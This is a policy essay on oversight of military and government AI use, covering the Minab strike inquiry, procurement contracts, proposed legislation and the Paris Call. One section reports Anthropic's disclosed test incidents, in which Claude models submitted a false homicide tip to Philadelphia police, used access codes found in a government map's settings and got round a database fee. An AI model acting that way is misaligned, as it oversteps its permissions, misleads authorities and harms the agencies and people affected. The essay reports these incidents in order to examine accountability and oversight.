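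Amodei probably could not say more because Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude on a classified network. If anyone kept those requests, the Pentagon or its contractors have them. He could therefore describe the rule that a human decides, but he could not know whether the person who decided about Minab had really examined the target.

On November 26, almost nine months after the strike on a school in Iran, the Pentagon had still not published the findings of its investigation, according to Newsweek. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On July 13, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported that lawmakers had demanded the findings, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon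 release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

Some details may need to stay secret, such as how the United States collects intelligence in Iran. The Pentagon could still disclose how old the information about the building was, whether software proposed the building as a target, and what checks followed. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether to blame the people who kept the records, the makers of the software, or the commanders who relied on both.

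### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic made the second failure public in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. On July 18, the company was running an automated test in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

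Claude filled in the site's tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic thought Claude was only producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone.

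Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site had marked Claude's false tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police found it in the site's records after Anthropic told them about it. They still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic discovered the fake tip on September 28, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the police on October 7 or 8. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) described Anthropic as taking two months to report the incident, but for most of that time Anthropic didn't know about it. A law requiring companies to report such incidents as soon as they discover them would have shortened the delay by only nine or ten days. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have needed to monitor its own test more closely.

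Other cases in Anthropic's report involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Claude Mythos 5, for example, found working access codes in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. It also searched a state agency's database without paying the required fee. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

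Anthropic said the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". It briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the agencies publicly, partly at their request. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live internet access for its internal tests.

Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's centre for testing AI, now works at Transluce, an organisation that examines AI systems. He welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for credible third-party verification. The Philadelphia case supports his point. The police could confirm that the tip was harmless only because Anthropic told them where to look, and no outsider can yet say whether the company found every such incident.

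### Government by contract

Anthropic answered to itself in the Philadelphia case. But when the military uses a company's model, much of what each side owes the other depends on a contract. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman (2026) argues that the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract", in which agreements between the Pentagon and individual companies settle questions that Congress would normally decide. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks such agreements are badly suited to domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight.

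The rights of each side depend on how the government buys the model.

| Purchasing route | Where the terms come from | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard federal contract | Federal procurement rules supply default clauses | The company usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards |
| Other Transaction agreement | The two sides negotiate them | They follow whatever procedure they agreed on, if they agreed on one |
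| Through another contractor, such as Palantir | A separate commercial agreement between that contractor and the developer may apply | The developer's own agreement with the government may not settle it |

Anthropic used the last two routes at once. It signed an Other Transaction agreement with the Pentagon in 2025, while Claude reached Maven through Palantir. Anthropic's rights over Claude could therefore differ depending on which office was using it.

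None of these routes lets a company quickly stop a use it considers forbidden. Under a standard contract, a company that complains may wait months or years for a decision, and the usual remedy is money. It can end the contract if the terms allow, but by then the government has already done what the company objected to. The government also might not let it leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

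Contract rules also bind only the parties. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance did not restrict what the Pentagon could do with another company's model. The public often can't read the rules. OpenAI announced its February agreement without saying what type of contract it was, and published only some of the language. Without the full text, outsiders could not judge how enforceable the agreement's limits were.

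The rules can also change quickly. OpenAI negotiated its agreement in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it had been "rushed". By March 2, after employees and customers protested, he was announcing amendments on X. No court or legislature had reviewed the terms. The amendments tightened the limits on surveillance, but a company and a government can loosen limits the same way, and they don't have to announce it.

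Tillipman's reading of the new surveillance clause shows how much can depend on a few words. The clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the government is the first to interpret, and it forbids only intentional surveillance of Americans. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the answer includes a detailed profile of an American who once wrote to the suspect. The Pentagon could argue that the clause did not apply because the analyst did not set out to monitor that American.

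Some contract terms could become general rules without a debate or vote in Congress, because a clause that every supplier has to sign works much like a regulation. By March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed a clause similar to Hegseth's "any lawful use". Its draft would also prohibit AI systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies.

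### What contracts do well

The best defence of contracts is that they are fast and enforceable. OpenAI and the Pentagon revised their surveillance terms within days, while Congress might have taken years, if it acted at all. A contract can also be written for a particular model and updated when that model improves.

OpenAI can also use the safeguards it runs to help enforce its terms. Tillipman accepts that these may be the most meaningful protection available, since they can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a court usually acts only afterwards. But the agreement's published terms don't specify what happens if a safeguard blocks a lawful use. In his January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models free of policy constraints that may limit lawful military uses, so the department would probably expect OpenAI to allow the use.

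The argument from speed is therefore stronger than the argument from enforceability. When the government retaliated against Anthropic, the company won part of its case under a statute and the First Amendment. No term in its Pentagon agreement could have stopped the Treasury from dropping Claude.

Contracts also leave out the people with the most to lose. Americans whose data the Pentagon buys are not parties to OpenAI's agreement, and families in Minab were not parties to Palantir's. These people had no say in the terms and normally cannot enforce them. Contracts work well for settling prices, technical support and testing, but poorly for deciding whom a state may watch or kill.

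### Rules from Congress

A statute could say when the military may use AI to analyse Americans' data, how a person must check targets that software proposes, and which records the military must keep. It would bind every agency and cover every supplier's model, so the Pentagon could not avoid a limit by switching companies. The annual defence authorisation act, in which Congress sets Pentagon policy, would be a natural place for such rules.

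Both sides in the Anthropic dispute have reason to support Congress writing the limits. Companies would then have less reason to add their own, and the phrase "any lawful use" would be less worrying.

Congress might write bad rules, or good ones that soon go out of date. A detailed definition of an autonomous weapon could miss next year's system, and a majority could decide to permit the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent. A new law would achieve little if the Pentagon interpreted it in secret. Congress would do better to combine a few broad limits with lasting duties, such as keeping logs, giving them to an inspector outside the chain of command, and publishing by a fixed date the main findings of an inquiry into civilian deaths. That last duty would address the silence over Minab, and it does not depend on how any model works.

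The best-known bills of 2026 deal with other problems. Lawmakers proposed two in July, on halting models and auditing security. Both are aimed at developers, not at the armed forces that use their products, and neither has created a general federal duty yet. An audit requirement might have helped Anthropic find the Philadelphia tip sooner, if the auditors had examined how the company monitored its tests.

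### More suppliers and longer support

The Pentagon could change its purchasing without waiting for Congress. It could require each important programme to work with at least two developers' models, which would make the next replacement faster. It could also make suppliers promise to maintain their products for a set number of years, which would make it harder for a developer to withhold fixes or updates during a dispute. Britain's procurement rules already emphasise long-term support.

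The Pentagon already has a policy of using several models, although a second model costs money even when nobody uses it. Long-term support is awkward because models become outdated within months. A developer could keep an old model running for five years, but few users would want it, so a useful promise of support would also have to cover its successors.

These measures protect the government but do not make it accountable. With more suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily drop one that objects to something improper. Altman told his employees that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If he is right, competition will favor the supplier that sets the fewest conditions. Buying from several companies makes military operations more reliable, but limits on those operations have to come from somewhere else.

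### A regulated utility or a public developer

Governments often regulate essential companies, such as electricity suppliers, as utilities. The company stays private but must serve customers on published terms, and a regulator supervises its prices and reliability. A "national security utility" would apply this model to frontier AI. Developers would have to supply approved government users, and a regulator would decide which conditions they could attach. The Pentagon could not punish a company for an approved condition, and the company could not add new ones during an operation.

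Regulating AI developers like utilities would bring disputes into the open, but it could also leave a developer with as little power to refuse government requests as AT&T had. A regulator under political pressure might approve every request, and a company's refusal would then no longer serve as a warning to the public. Utility regulation also works best for a stable service with one local supplier, while several AI developers compete and replace their models every few months. No US law treats a frontier developer this way, and the closest existing power is the Defense Production Act.

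A government could instead train and run its own models. Officials would then control the training, the safeguards and the logs, and no private owner could withdraw the service. Switzerland's Apertus shows that this is possible, but also how far such a model can fall behind the leading models. To compete at the frontier, a government would have to keep spending billions and persuade researchers to leave companies that pay much better. No government is known to run a programme on that scale.

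Public ownership would not guarantee accountability either. In Bloomberg's account of Minab, the outdated intelligence and the staff cuts were the government's failures, and the Pentagon has kept its findings secret although no company can stop it from publishing them. A developer inside the Pentagon would also have no independent reason to object to how the Pentagon used its models. Public ownership makes more sense for civilian work, or as a fallback in case a supplier leaves, than as a way to control military use.

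### An allied project

Belfield proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the companies would share the costs of securing advanced models. The project could also give allies a recognised place in decisions about those models. A treaty could guarantee partners continued access during a dispute and create one body to investigate failures. Such a treaty would be worth more to a country like France than a promise from Anthropic alone.

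The project would require the United States to accept limits on a power it has just discovered. The United States has the companies and most of the chips, so it could dominate the project or ignore it. A guarantee is of little use to allies if the strongest member can suspend it. The project could also put the supplier, the customer and the inspector in one organisation, where all three would have reason to protect the organisation's reputation, so the design would need to include an independent inspector from the start. The project is still only a proposal, and the British and American testing institutes fall far short of it.

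### Protecting companies from the state

A company that reports a problem or refuses a contract term needs to know that the government will not retaliate by destroying its other business. Congress could limit supply chain risk designations to covert or malicious acts, as Judge Henderson thought the law already did. It could also require officials to notify a company and hear its reply before excluding it, except in an emergency. And it could bar the person negotiating the contract from writing the risk assessment.

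A government may have secret evidence that a supplier is planning sabotage, and advance notice could give the supplier time to act or hide the evidence. An emergency exception to the notice requirement would cover that case, but officials who dislike a supplier could be tempted to claim an emergency where none exists. A judge could guard against this by examining the secret evidence within days.

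These protections need not help an unelected company impose its views on an elected government, though others would object that they do. The Pentagon could still end the contract and buy from someone else. It would lose only the power to treat an open disagreement as sabotage. The protections also matter for the other proposals, because auditors and legislators depend on companies being willing to describe what went wrong.

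For now, the protection comes from the courts, and it is incomplete because Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit reached opposite results. Much of the D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate", so Congress could settle the question by defining it.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting where several governments and companies tried to agree on common responsibilities. About 50 people joined by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, as did four civil society organisations.

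Published lists of the signers differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The extra states may have signed later, since the declaration remained open to new signatures, but that would not explain why Sakana AI is missing.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. SpaceX and Palantir are not on either published list. France therefore has a promise from Anthropic and OpenAI but not from the US government, which can order both companies to stop serving French customers.

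The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive evaluation results, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers agreed to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments agreed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. The document sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limit on acceptable risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked means of enforcement.

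That criticism is fair. The declaration sets no deadline for reporting an incident, so Anthropic could wait 81 days to tell a police department about a false tip and still comply. Developers also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but that promise is only as demanding as the standards. They promised to build ways to shut down models "within their control", but Anthropic does not control the copies of Claude it has handed over to the Pentagon. The declaration does not mention military use, so nothing in it would have helped to explain Minab.

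The White House accord of September is also voluntary, but it has dates for some first steps. The Paris signatories could do the same for the promises that are easiest to check. Outsiders can see whether a public repository of evaluations exists and which companies have contributed to it. If the signatories set a date for opening that repository and a maximum time for reporting serious incidents, outsiders could tell which of them had kept their word.
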